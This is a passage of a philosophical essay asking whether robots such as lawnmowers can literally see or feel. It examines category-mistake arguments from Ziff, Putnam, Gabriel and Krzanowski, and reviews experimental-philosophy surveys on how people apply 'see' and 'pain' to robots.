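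Questions give slightly better evidence. "Does the number two see the wall?" leaves a listener wondering what the speaker could mean, and "Does the stone see the wall?" is almost as puzzling. But a customer in a garden shop might well ask, "Does the mower see the wall?" People also understand "Does the mower feel the grass?", and most would probably just answer no. If that question took it for granted that mowers can feel, a plain "no" should be uncomfortable, as it is when someone who knows that George never smoked is asked, "Did George stop smoking?" Still, a plain "no" isn't decisive, because someone in a hurry might also give one to "Is the number two blue?"

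Another test gives the opposite result. Linguists have noticed that people can object to something a speaker has taken for granted by saying "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that..." When someone says it was John who robbed the bank, a listener can reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that someone robbed the bank." It would be strange to reply that she had no idea that John robbed it, because that is what the speaker was telling her. If a neighbor says that his mower feels the grass, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that mowers could feel anything" is a natural reply. So someone who uses "feels" does seem to take for granted that the subject can feel. "Sees" may work similarly, but if the neighbor says that his mower sees the wall, the natural reply is "I had no idea that it had a camera," and he can answer by pointing to the camera.

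The difference also shows up in the words for lacking a sense. A stone doesn't see, but we wouldn't call it blind. We would more readily call a mower blind if it had mud on its camera, but we wouldn't call it numb because it doesn't feel the grass. Many speakers seem to treat a mower as the sort of thing that can see or fail to see, but not feel or fail to feel. Some of them may be using "blind" figuratively, though, and if so, the contrast is little evidence of whether mowers literally see.

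Readers could follow all four sentences in a story. A children's book could begin with the number two seeing a wall and deciding to climb it, and young readers would have no trouble following it. This is more evidence that category mistakes have meanings. But a number can't see, so being able to follow a story in which something happens doesn't show that it is possible.

### Electrodes and sour trains

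If category mistakes are odd in a distinctive way, reading one might produce a distinctive pattern of brain activity. When a reader reaches a word that doesn't fit, electrodes on the scalp usually record a stronger negative voltage about 400 milliseconds later, which is called an N400 effect. In 2004, Peter Hagoort and colleagues gave people sentences saying that Dutch trains were yellow, white or sour. Dutch trains are yellow, so "white" made the sentence false and "sour" made it a category mistake. Both words produced an N400 effect with the same timing and a very similar distribution over the scalp, though the effect was slightly larger for "sour".

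Even a merely unexpected word can have this effect. In another experiment, people read that the owners of a hotel wanted it to look like a tropical resort and had planted rows of tulips along the driveway. "Tulips" produced a larger N400 than "palms", though planting tulips is neither false nor nonsensical.

Some category mistakes don't produce the effect. In 2003, Gina Kuperberg and colleagues expected to find it when people read "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam," but they found no significant effect. They found a later, positive wave instead, which usually follows grammatical errors. They suggest that readers may have tried to repair the sentence so that someone was eating the eggs.

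So no known brain signal accompanies all category mistakes and nothing else. Perhaps category mistakes aren't a distinct kind of sentence. Or perhaps they are, but readers can reach the same feeling of oddness through different kinds of processing, some of which scalp electrodes can't detect. In either case, recording people's brains while they read "The mower feels the grass" couldn't settle the dispute about robots, because a strong N400 effect might mean only that they hadn't expected the word "feels".

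### Ziff's tired robot

Paul Ziff gave the best-known argument that robot feelings are impossible because of what words mean. In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), he claims that only expressions for living things can go with "feels tired" when we speak literally. Long, who quotes the paper in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, treats this as a claim about language and not about what engineers can achieve. The argument is short:

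1. In its literal sense, "feels tired" applies only to living things.
2. Robots are mechanisms and aren't alive.
3. "The robot feels tired" therefore can't be literally true.

According to Long, Ziff considers "The robot feels tired" contradictory. A contradictory sentence still has meaning, since we understand "He is a married bachelor" well enough to know that it is false. If Ziff is right, "The robot doesn't feel tired" is true, and it at least sounds true.

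The first premise is the weak one. Everything that people used to describe as feeling tired was alive, so they would have spoken the same way whether the meaning of "feels" restricted it to living things or they just believed that only living things can feel. Magidor's discussion of "is green" shows a way to tell these apart. She concludes that the phrase takes for granted only that its subject has a color, not that it is a physical object. Her evidence is that a philosopher can point out that afterimages have colors too, then describe one of her own as green, and what she says sounds fine, even though an afterimage, which someone sees after staring at a bright light, isn't a physical object.

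We can try the same thing with Ziff's example. Suppose a roboticist says, "Not only living things get tired, robots do too. This robot, for example, feels tired." Most listeners would think she was wrong or joking, but they would understand her. So "feels tired" seems to presuppose only that its subject can feel, not that it is alive. Ziff could reply that she has changed the meaning of "feels", but he would then need evidence besides her applying the word to a robot.

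Ziff also says that robots may calculate but can't literally reason, and that they may take things but can't literally borrow them. The borrowing example is convincing, because borrowing involves accepting an obligation to return something. The calculating example raises a problem for him. People calculated long before machines did, so a rule based on earlier usage would also have implied that robots can't literally calculate. If "calculate" could come to apply literally to machines, he needs to explain why "feel" couldn't.

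Ziff argues that what a robot does depends on the whim of its maker, who could build it to act tired after lifting a feather. He concludes that there are psychological truths only about the people who make robots. This argument is about how robots work, so it would be just as good or bad in a language with different rules for "feels". It also applies best to a robot that plays back fixed routines. Putnam imagines a robot that is as helpless as a baby at first and grows up among people. It might later invent a joke that its programmer didn't write and perhaps couldn't have predicted. Putnam adds that if surgeons one day reprogrammed a criminal into a good citizen, the citizen would still have a mind as long as he could go on learning and changing.

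### Putnam's decision

Putnam also discusses an argument he heard from Ziff in conversation. Suppose something in the garden looks and grows like a flower, but when we take it apart, we find gears and tiny furnaces. We say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". On this argument, structure, not behavior, determines whether a thing is alive. A robot has the structure of a mechanism, so it isn't alive, and if it isn't alive, it isn't conscious.

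Putnam replies that plants are a special case because they do so little that we naturally judge them by their structure. When something looks and acts like an animal, the way its behavior is organized counts for more. He imagines two androids with the same psychology, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. By Ziff's argument, the soft one might be alive and conscious while the hard one was a mere machine. Putnam doubts that this follows from the meaning of "alive". He thinks we have two standards for life that normally agree but conflict in the case of robots, which is why robots seem obviously mechanical to some people and obviously alive to others.

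Putnam also argues that if Ziff were right, we could no more imagine a robot in love than a married bachelor, yet science fiction readers easily imagine robots in love. This argument is less persuasive, because readers can also follow a story about a number that feels happy. Putnam could reply that they are imagining a little character shaped like a number, not an actual number. But he says something similar about robots, that when he imagines being a conscious robot, he is really imagining being a human who looks down at metal feet and mistakenly thinks he is a robot.

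Refuting Ziff's argument doesn't show that any robot is conscious. To see whether anything else settles the question, Putnam considers a robot called Oscar, who obeys the same psychological laws as human beings. Oscar can learn, prefer one thing to another and report what he sees. When he looks at a rose, he is in a state that does for him what the sensation of red does for us. Putnam asks whether Oscar really has the sensation and works through the possible answers.

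If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we say, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious. So the fact that the robot Oscar is an artifact whose makers determined his behavior doesn't show that he lacks experience, though some people would say it does.

Others would attribute experience to the robot Oscar because they think psychological words get their whole meaning from a theory of how mental states cause one another and lead to behavior, and Oscar fits that theory as well as we do. But if "pain" were a theoretical word like that, any report of pain would depend on a theory that might be false, and it would make sense to say, "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure." Putnam thinks saying this doesn't make sense, since people use "pain" to report what they feel and not only to explain behavior.

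A third answer is that Oscar either has the sensation or lacks it, but we can never know which. Putnam replies by imagining that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows everything about the physical makeup and psychology of these ROBOTS, but still wonders whether they have sensations. Putnam thinks it is clear to us that the robot philosopher isn't missing a hidden fact. The philosopher believes he is only because his question is grammatical and he can picture both answers. Putnam thinks we are in the same position when we wonder about Oscar.

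Putnam concludes that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery." We have to decide whether to accept robots like Oscar as members of our linguistic community. If we accept them, we can find out whether one of them is conscious by the same methods we use with each other. Until we decide, the sentence "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false, even though we understand it. Putnam would prefer to accept them. He thinks discriminating between robots and people because their parts are hard or soft would be as silly as discriminating by skin color.

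The example of the ROBOTS isn't as clear as Putnam thinks. Someone who believes that there is a hidden fact about Oscar can say that there is also one about the ROBOTS, and that the robot philosopher is right to wonder. Now suppose we are the artifacts, and our creators haven't yet decided whether to admit us to their community. A man with a toothache is in pain whatever they decide. Putnam could answer that his conclusion concerns only the creators' sentence "Humans are conscious", which may lack a truth value in their language even though "I am in pain" is true in the man's. But then the decision settles only how the creators will use a word. They still need to know whether humans feel pain before doing anything that might hurt us.

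*Mere Robots and Others*, a comment published with Putnam's paper, says that Putnam is "too ready to give robots the vote." It agrees that we might come to treat a talkative robot as one of us, but doubts that Putnam's assumptions about human beings are clear when he says that a robot could share their psychology.

The robotic lawnmower is nothing like Oscar. Putnam mentions the mechanical mice that the engineer Claude Shannon built to model a theory of learning, and says nobody would claim they were alive or conscious. The mower that learned to avoid mud is more like one of these mice. Its owner doesn't have to make the kind of decision about it that Putnam describes, and she can say it doesn't feel the grass without first deciding what to say about Oscar.

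### Gabriel's garden robot

The German philosopher Markus Gabriel, in *Could a Robot be Conscious?*, gives "No" as the shortest answer to his title. In his view, to exist is to appear in some domain of objects, or "field of sense". The Vatican belongs to history, the number five belongs to mathematics, and no single domain contains everything. If we forget which domain something belongs to, we make category mistakes, and Gabriel says the idea of conscious robots "potentially" rests on one. He compares robots to beaches. Someone who destroyed his garden robot would harm him but couldn't harm the robot, just as nobody harms a beach by picking up a handful of sand.

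The theory of domains doesn't by itself establish that attributing experience to a robot is a category mistake. Even if numbers and popes belong to different domains, we still need a reason to put robots in the same domain as beaches rather than bees. Robots and bees both have bodies in space and respond to what is around them, so the difference between them can't be as simple as the one between the Vatican and the number five.

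Gabriel then concedes that it is apparently at least logically possible for a robot to be conscious. He calls this possibility "extremely weak", meaning that nothing we know supports it and that we have no reason to think it contradictory. He says it is just as possible that a sandstorm is conscious. This may be the right attitude to present-day mowers, but it is a strange one to take to a category mistake. We have a reason to think that a blue number is impossible, and we don't treat it as a remote possibility that still lacks evidence.

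Gabriel therefore relies mainly on a different argument, which he calls biological externalism. When Aristotle talked about water, he was talking about something made of H₂O molecules, although he had never heard of them. He might reasonably have thought that water was something else, and he would have been wrong. Gabriel thinks the word "consciousness" works the same way. People have always used such words for processes in living bodies, so the words refer to something with biological preconditions, whether or not the speaker knows what these are. If he is right, nobody could build a conscious robot entirely out of inanimate matter.

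The comparison with water is useful, but chemists found out that water is H₂O by analyzing it, and Gabriel admits that we don't yet know even the minimal brain processes that go with consciousness. We know only that every being we are sure is conscious is alive, and this doesn't show that life is part of what the word "consciousness" refers to. People first knew magnetism from lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock. If they had concluded that only rocks could be magnetic, they would have been wrong, because the same phenomenon occurs in a coil of wire carrying a current. Consciousness may be tied to life as water is to H₂O, or it may also occur in other things, as magnetism does. We can't tell which by considering how people first learned the word.

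Gabriel also recognizes that his argument doesn't rule out a robot controlled by lab-grown brain tissue. He suspects that such a robot is biologically impossible, because brain tissue develops and works only as part of an organism, but he describes this as an empirical claim. He allows that a robot with the right biological hardware, in a setting that did the job of an organism, could be conscious. This differs from a category mistake, such as calling the number two blue, which no change of parts could make true.

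### Krzanowski on the proposed moratorium

The same charge has come up in a dispute about research policy. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues, as quoted in Krzanowski's *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), that we shouldn't risk an explosion of suffering in machines. We have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so we can't calculate the risk, and Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take an incalculable risk of so much suffering.

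Krzanowski answers that the argument rests on a category error. He lists "Robots have feelings" as a modern example of the same mistake as "The number two is blue". He defines the error, following a dictionary, as assigning something a quality that can "properly" belong only to things of another category. Magidor discusses the same definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and finds it too vague. If "properly" means "truly", then "Two is odd" would count as a category mistake, because oddness truly belongs only to odd numbers, even though the sentence is just false. "Robots have feelings" could likewise be false of every robot without being a category mistake.

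The error Krzanowski describes in detail would be an unjustified inference, not a category mistake. He says that Metzinger starts with living things that really suffer, moves to imaginary conscious machines, and ends with claims about real future machines, all without justification. But a prediction about something that doesn't exist yet can lack justification and still make sense. An engineer who worries that a bridge will collapse if the city builds it from the current plans also moves from an imaginary bridge to a real one. She needs good evidence about steel and loads, and without it her worry is unfounded but not nonsensical.

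Metzinger's ban would be pointless if it were nonsense to say that robots have feelings, but Krzanowski doesn't go that far. He accepts that Metzinger's assumption involves no logical contradiction, and he sees "some truth" in the idea that it is safer to assume that machines could suffer. He also quotes the engineer Igor Aleksander, who thinks the category mistake is to equate conscious machines with living ones, because living things have drives and needs that a designed machine lacks. Aleksander's warning makes sense only if machines can be conscious.

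Krzanowski reasonably objects to one assumption, that an artificial mind would be like ours in every respect, including the capacity to suffer. But Metzinger holds that a conscious system can suffer only if it meets further conditions, such as having a model of itself as a subject and being able to be in states that are bad for it. The argument for the ban also doesn't require certainty that machines will suffer, only that we can't put a limit on the risk. To answer it, Krzanowski would have to show that the risk is small or that a ban would do more harm than good, and he can't show either by classifying sentences.

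### Claims about words and claims about nature

Ziff's first premise is a claim about English, so the evidence for it has to come from how people use "feels" and how they react to unusual uses. But their reactions also depend on what they believe. Magidor's example is "The priest is pregnant," which sounds like a category mistake to people who take it for granted that all priests are men, but normal to people who know that some churches ordain women. Researchers could test for the same effect with robots by asking people to suppose that scientists had discovered feelings in a certain robot, and then seeing whether "It feels tired" still sounded wrong. If it did, Ziff would have some support. If it didn't, the oddness came from what people believed about robots, and using it as evidence for that belief would be circular.

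The priest example also shows that a sentence can sound like a category mistake and be true. The people who find it odd may not know that their new priest is a woman, and she may be pregnant. If "The mower feels the grass" is odd for the same kind of reason, its oddness doesn't even show that it is false.

Gabriel's biological externalism is mostly a claim about nature. Like Seth and other biological naturalists, he needs evidence that consciousness depends on something only living bodies have. It is hard to see how anyone could get that evidence from the meaning of a word. Putnam's view is about words, but it also depends on the claim that a complete physical and psychological description of Oscar would leave nothing out. Anyone who agrees with Nagel will reject this, since Nagel thinks such a description could leave out what it is like to be Oscar.

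Someone could still insist that mowers belong to the wrong category for experience, whatever people say or believe about them. She could support this by explaining why the category excludes experience, as we can for numbers and colors. A number has no surface or location, so no light can fall on it. But a mower is in the garden, it has parts, and what happens to it changes what it does next. She would have to name something a mower couldn't have, such as a metabolism or needs of its own, and show that experience requires it.

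Even if the critic showed that it is a category mistake to say a robot "feels", she would need a separate argument for "sees". When the neighbor says that his mower sees the wall, a listener may take for granted only that the mower can detect walls, which the camera mower can. To show that this sentence is also a category mistake, the critic would need to argue that nothing can see unless it can feel.

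## What do people mean when they say that a robot sees?

A critic might say that being able to feel is part of what the word "see" means. If she is right, people should be reluctant to say that a robot sees unless they also think it can feel. Experimental philosophers, who use surveys to study how people apply concepts, have tested this prediction.

### Jimmy and Timmy

*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2010) reports the best-known experiment. Participants in two groups read about Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms. One group read that Jimmy, as instructed, found a red box among boxes of different colors and put it in front of a door. The other read that the red box gave Jimmy an electric shock, and that the robot didn't try to move the box again. Two more groups read the same stories about Timmy, a normal undergraduate.

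Each participant then answered one question, such as "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Of the 671 people who completed the survey, Sytsma and Machery excluded 68, including some who thought "see red" meant "get angry". That left 372 philosophers and 231 non-philosophers. Participants counted as philosophers if they had graduate training or an undergraduate major in philosophy, completed or in progress.

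The table gives the average ratings, with the number of people in each group in brackets. The non-philosophers' groups add up to only 228.

| Question | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did Timmy see red? | 5.90 (92) | 5.98 (55) |
| Did Timmy feel pain? | 6.44 (84) | 6.15 (62) |
| Did Jimmy see red? | 3.48 (96) | 5.15 (52) |
| Did Jimmy feel pain? | 2.02 (100) | 2.54 (59) |

Non-philosophers tended to agree that the robot saw red but deny that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery think this is a problem for philosophers who say that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone who has it. Seeing red and feeling pain are standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, because there is something it is like to do either. If everyone recognized what the two have in common, people who thought the robot had no experiences should have denied that it did either. Sytsma and Machery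 conclude that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

But the philosophers also rated the robot higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, by about 1.5 points, and their average for seeing red was closer to "not sure" than to "clearly no". Non-philosophers made the same distinction more strongly, with a gap of 2.6 points.

The original study was one of 40 that a project chose to repeat, and non-philosophers were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red (Wyrwa, 2022, *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*).

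### Why not pain?

Sytsma and Machery first suggested that ordinary people classify mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing red is usually neither. To test this, they asked 177 students and other non-philosophers in classrooms whether Jimmy, a robot, or Timmy, a human, had smelled bananas, vomit or isoamyl acetate. Isoamyl acetate is a chemical that smells of bananas, but someone who doesn't recognize the name won't think of it as pleasant or unpleasant. The average rating for the robot was 4.11 for bananas, 4.15 for vomit and 5.31 for isoamyl acetate. For Timmy, all three averages were around 5.5.

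This is weak evidence. Sytsma and Machery found a significant difference between the unfamiliar smell and the familiar ones when they compared them directly for the robot, but they found no significant effect of the kind of smell in their overall analysis.

The philosophers Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan ran two more experiments, on smells and emotions, and found that pleasantness made no difference. People's answers depended on the functions they assumed the robot had. If that is right, people might readily say that a robot built to find gas leaks smells gas, however nasty the smell. This could also explain the original result, since a robot that sorts boxes by color has an obvious use for seeing red but not for feeling pain.

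Sytsma has since given up the explanation based on pleasantness. He now thinks most people regard colors as belonging to objects and pains as belonging to parts of the body. On this account, people say Jimmy sees red because they take the red to be on the box, and deny that the robot feels pain because they think there is none in its metal arm.

Some findings about pain support him. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter describes a survey about an injured soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over. Most philosophers would say he has no pain until he feels it, but 70.2% of participants said he had pain during the battle and didn't feel it. Other researchers have found that such answers depend heavily on context, so people may not have one settled idea of pain.

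People also hesitate about pain when no machine is involved. In *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, Sytsma and Snater report a survey of 886 people who imagined that scientists had made a duplicate of them. The duplicate was either an android controlled by a perfect computer simulation of their brain or a molecule-by-molecule copy of their body. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed about equally that the android and the physical copy would see colors (5.61 and 5.66). They were less sure that either would feel pain when injured (4.25 for the android and 4.88 for the copy). The gap between seeing and pain was more than half as large for the physical copy as for the android.

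### Did "saw" only mean "detected"?

The most common criticism of the Jimmy experiment, the ambiguity objection, is that "see" can mean either just picking up information about colors or having a visual experience. If non-philosophers had the first meaning in mind, they could agree that the robot saw red without attributing any experience to it. Philosophers might have given lower ratings only because they had the second meaning in mind.

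Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants had said "saw" because the survey gave them no other way to acknowledge what the robot had done. They repeated the experiment with a green box and asked people to choose all the statements that seemed right from a list that included "Jimmy detected green", "Jimmy saw green" and "Jimmy identified the green box." For the robot, 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "saw", compared with 16 of 28 (57%) for Timmy.

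Sytsma (2013), in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, points out that the list must have been flawed, because only half the participants agreed that Timmy, a normal human, had detected green. He thought people might find it odd to say that someone sees "green" when other statements on the list mention "the green box". They might also have chosen "detected" because it came first, then skipped "saw" because it seemed to mean the same thing.

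He ran four new versions of the experiment, with a blue box:

- With nearly the same list and 90 participants, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. This was higher than 28%, but the difference could have been due to chance.
- When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box" and "detected the blue box", slightly more than half of those asked about Jimmy chose "saw".
- When he also put "saw" first and moved "detected" down the list, a larger majority chose "saw", and about as many chose "detected".
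- When he removed "detected" altogether, significantly more than half chose "saw", although they could still choose "identified" or "located".

These results show that many people will say the robot saw the box even when they have other words for what it did. They don't show what people mean by "saw", since someone who thinks the robot merely detected the box could choose "saw" as well as "identified". Sytsma even says people may treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this setting, which is close to the objection. To answer it, he would also have to show that most people don't have a second, richer meaning of "see" that they reserve for Timmy, and he can't show that with a list of statements.

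In 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir asked whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". Participants again tended to say yes to red and no to pain. But Sytsma and Machery had already explained in 2010 why such a question wouldn't answer the objection. In everyday English, they said, an experience is usually a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods. If so, people who agree that a robot is "experiencing red" may only mean that it has come across something red.

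### Asking about something people have no word for

Reuter argues that no everyday word, including "experience", means phenomenal consciousness. "Consciousness" appears 21,011 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others just mean being awake. In a database of conversations with children, "hurt" appears 4,348 times, but Reuter found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story.

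Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, raises another difficulty. Asking whether a robot "sees red" or "feels frustrated" may presuppose that the robot can have experiences. He therefore asked separately about experiencers and their states. He concluded that ordinary people do have an idea of the felt quality of experience but, unlike philosophers, think of it as something physical. Wyrwa objects that Peressini had to explain to participants what an "experiencer" was, so he may have measured how well they used a concept he had just taught them. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) replies to Peressini and to the ambiguity objection in general, and maintains that the original conclusion stands.

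Peressini's point about presupposition also affects how to read the low ratings for pain. A participant who gave the robot a 1 may have meant that it didn't feel pain or that the question made no sense, and the scale didn't distinguish between the two. A better survey would let people answer "this question makes no sense" and would include the same questions about a stone and the number two for comparison.

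Wyrwa thinks the experiments don't measure what researchers use them to measure. Two or three examples aren't enough to show whether people group experiences together. Researchers would have to include hearing, imagining, itching and so on, along with mental states that have no felt side, and check whether people sort them as philosophers do. Until someone does this, he says, we don't know whether ordinary people have the philosophers' concept. That seems right, so the Jimmy experiment is better evidence of how people use the words "see" and "pain" than of what they think experience is.

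Researchers can also define the philosophical idea and then ask people about it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They told participants that a system has subjective experience if it can experience things from one point of view, and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. The table gives the median estimates of the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each date.

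| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The estimates varied widely. A minority gave much higher numbers than the rest, which raised the average for 2024, for example, to 12% among researchers and 16% among the public. The figures are also more than two years old, and opinions may have changed as AI systems have improved.

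The public's low estimate for 2024 is hard to reconcile with the Jimmy experiment if people think that seeing involves experience. Jimmy is a much simpler machine than the AI systems of 2024, yet non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red. The simplest explanation, which is also the ambiguity objection, is that they didn't mean it had a visual experience. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two surveys asked different people different questions, and "AI systems" may have made people think of chatbots without cameras. But the comparison is some evidence that mentioning experience in a definition changes what people will say about machines.

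### "Its sensors were triggered"

In the Jimmy experiments, people responded to words the researchers had chosen, but Kopecka and Such (2025) let people choose their own in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanation they would expect it to give for actions such as watering a plant. The robots ranged from Toyota's Human Support Robot, a machine with a single gripper arm, to Nadine, which looks very much like a woman.

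Kopecka and Such classified 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot and 74% of those for Nadine as anthropomorphic, meaning that the explanations attributed mental capacities to the robot. Some people used ordinary perception words, as in "It saw creases in the fabric." Others avoided them and wrote that the robot had scanned something or that its sensors had been triggered. This second kind of wording was significantly more common for the Toyota robot than for the other two. Kopecka and Such suspect that people choose it to avoid treating the robot as if it had a mind.

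The high percentages don't show that two thirds or more of the explanations described the robot in psychological terms. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as an explanation that attributes perception, because a robot that gave this reason must have found out about the fridge. But a supermarket's stock computer could also order milk because the shelf was empty, and few people would say it had perceived the shelf. They likewise counted "To keep the plant healthy" as attributing a desire.

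Only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned feelings. In one of these, a person said that the robot was fed up with being indoors. This fits the Jimmy experiment, in which people were much more willing to say that a robot sees than that it feels pain. But people also have little reason to mention feelings when explaining household chores, even chores done by a person.

### Talking as if a machine had feelings

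People sometimes talk about robots as if they had feelings. Owners say their robot vacuum is sad when its battery dies, and viewers feel sorry for robots that stagger when someone kicks them. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz tells of a colonel who condemned a test as inhumane when it blew the legs off a mine-detecting robot. Many researchers conclude that people can't help believing that lifelike machines have feelings. Kate Darling, who writes about how people treat robots, thinks people may believe this subconsciously even if they would deny it.

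But people can talk and act this way without believing it. A child may say that her doll is upset about missing a trip to the playground, and cuddle it, without thinking that the doll has feelings. Pitying a crying robot may take less imagination than this, since people do it without trying, but it doesn't require belief either. Adults who cry at a cartoon also pity the character without trying, and they don't believe that the drawing is suffering.

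People can have subconscious beliefs. A man might be short with his mother-in-law because he believes that she resents him, though he sincerely denies it. One sharp remark wouldn't be enough evidence of this belief, but it would be more plausible if he also avoided her calls and found insults in her presents. An owner who pities her stuck robot vacuum may show no other sign of believing that it feels anything. She may leave it alone in the dark for a week and throw it out when a better model goes on sale. Pity and affectionate language aren't enough to show that most people believe machines have feelings, though some do, as a Google engineer did about a chatbot in 2022.

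"Sees" differs from "sad" in this respect. An owner who says that her mower saw the hedgehog usually believes that it detected the hedgehog and turned away because of it. She may even rely on this by letting the mower run at night. So she probably isn't pretending or joking. But she could rely on the mower in the same way if she thought it experienced nothing, so her behavior doesn't show whether she means more by "saw" than "detected".

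### What usage can and can't show

The surveys are good evidence that "the robot sees the box" doesn't sound odd to most people in the way that "the number two sees the box" does. So a critic can't show that robots don't see just by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "see". She might say that people were using the word loosely, but she would then need evidence that its strict meaning includes experience. The philosophers' lower ratings aren't enough, since their training may have taught them to hear the word that way.

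The surveys can't show that the robot really sees, because many people can be wrong about the same thing. Most people once called whales fish, and the sentence "A whale is a fish" would not have sounded odd to them. Likewise, the AI researchers' estimates show what they expect, but they can know how to build a system without knowing what produces experience.

The participants also knew too little about Jimmy to judge whether the robot perceived the box. They read that it had a camera and moved the right box, but not how it told the colors apart. It might have looked for a fixed signal from the camera and failed when someone dimmed the lights, or it might have allowed for the lighting and recognized the same red surface at noon and at dusk. The story fits both possibilities, but by Burge's standard, only a robot that allowed for the lighting would be a candidate for perceiving the box.
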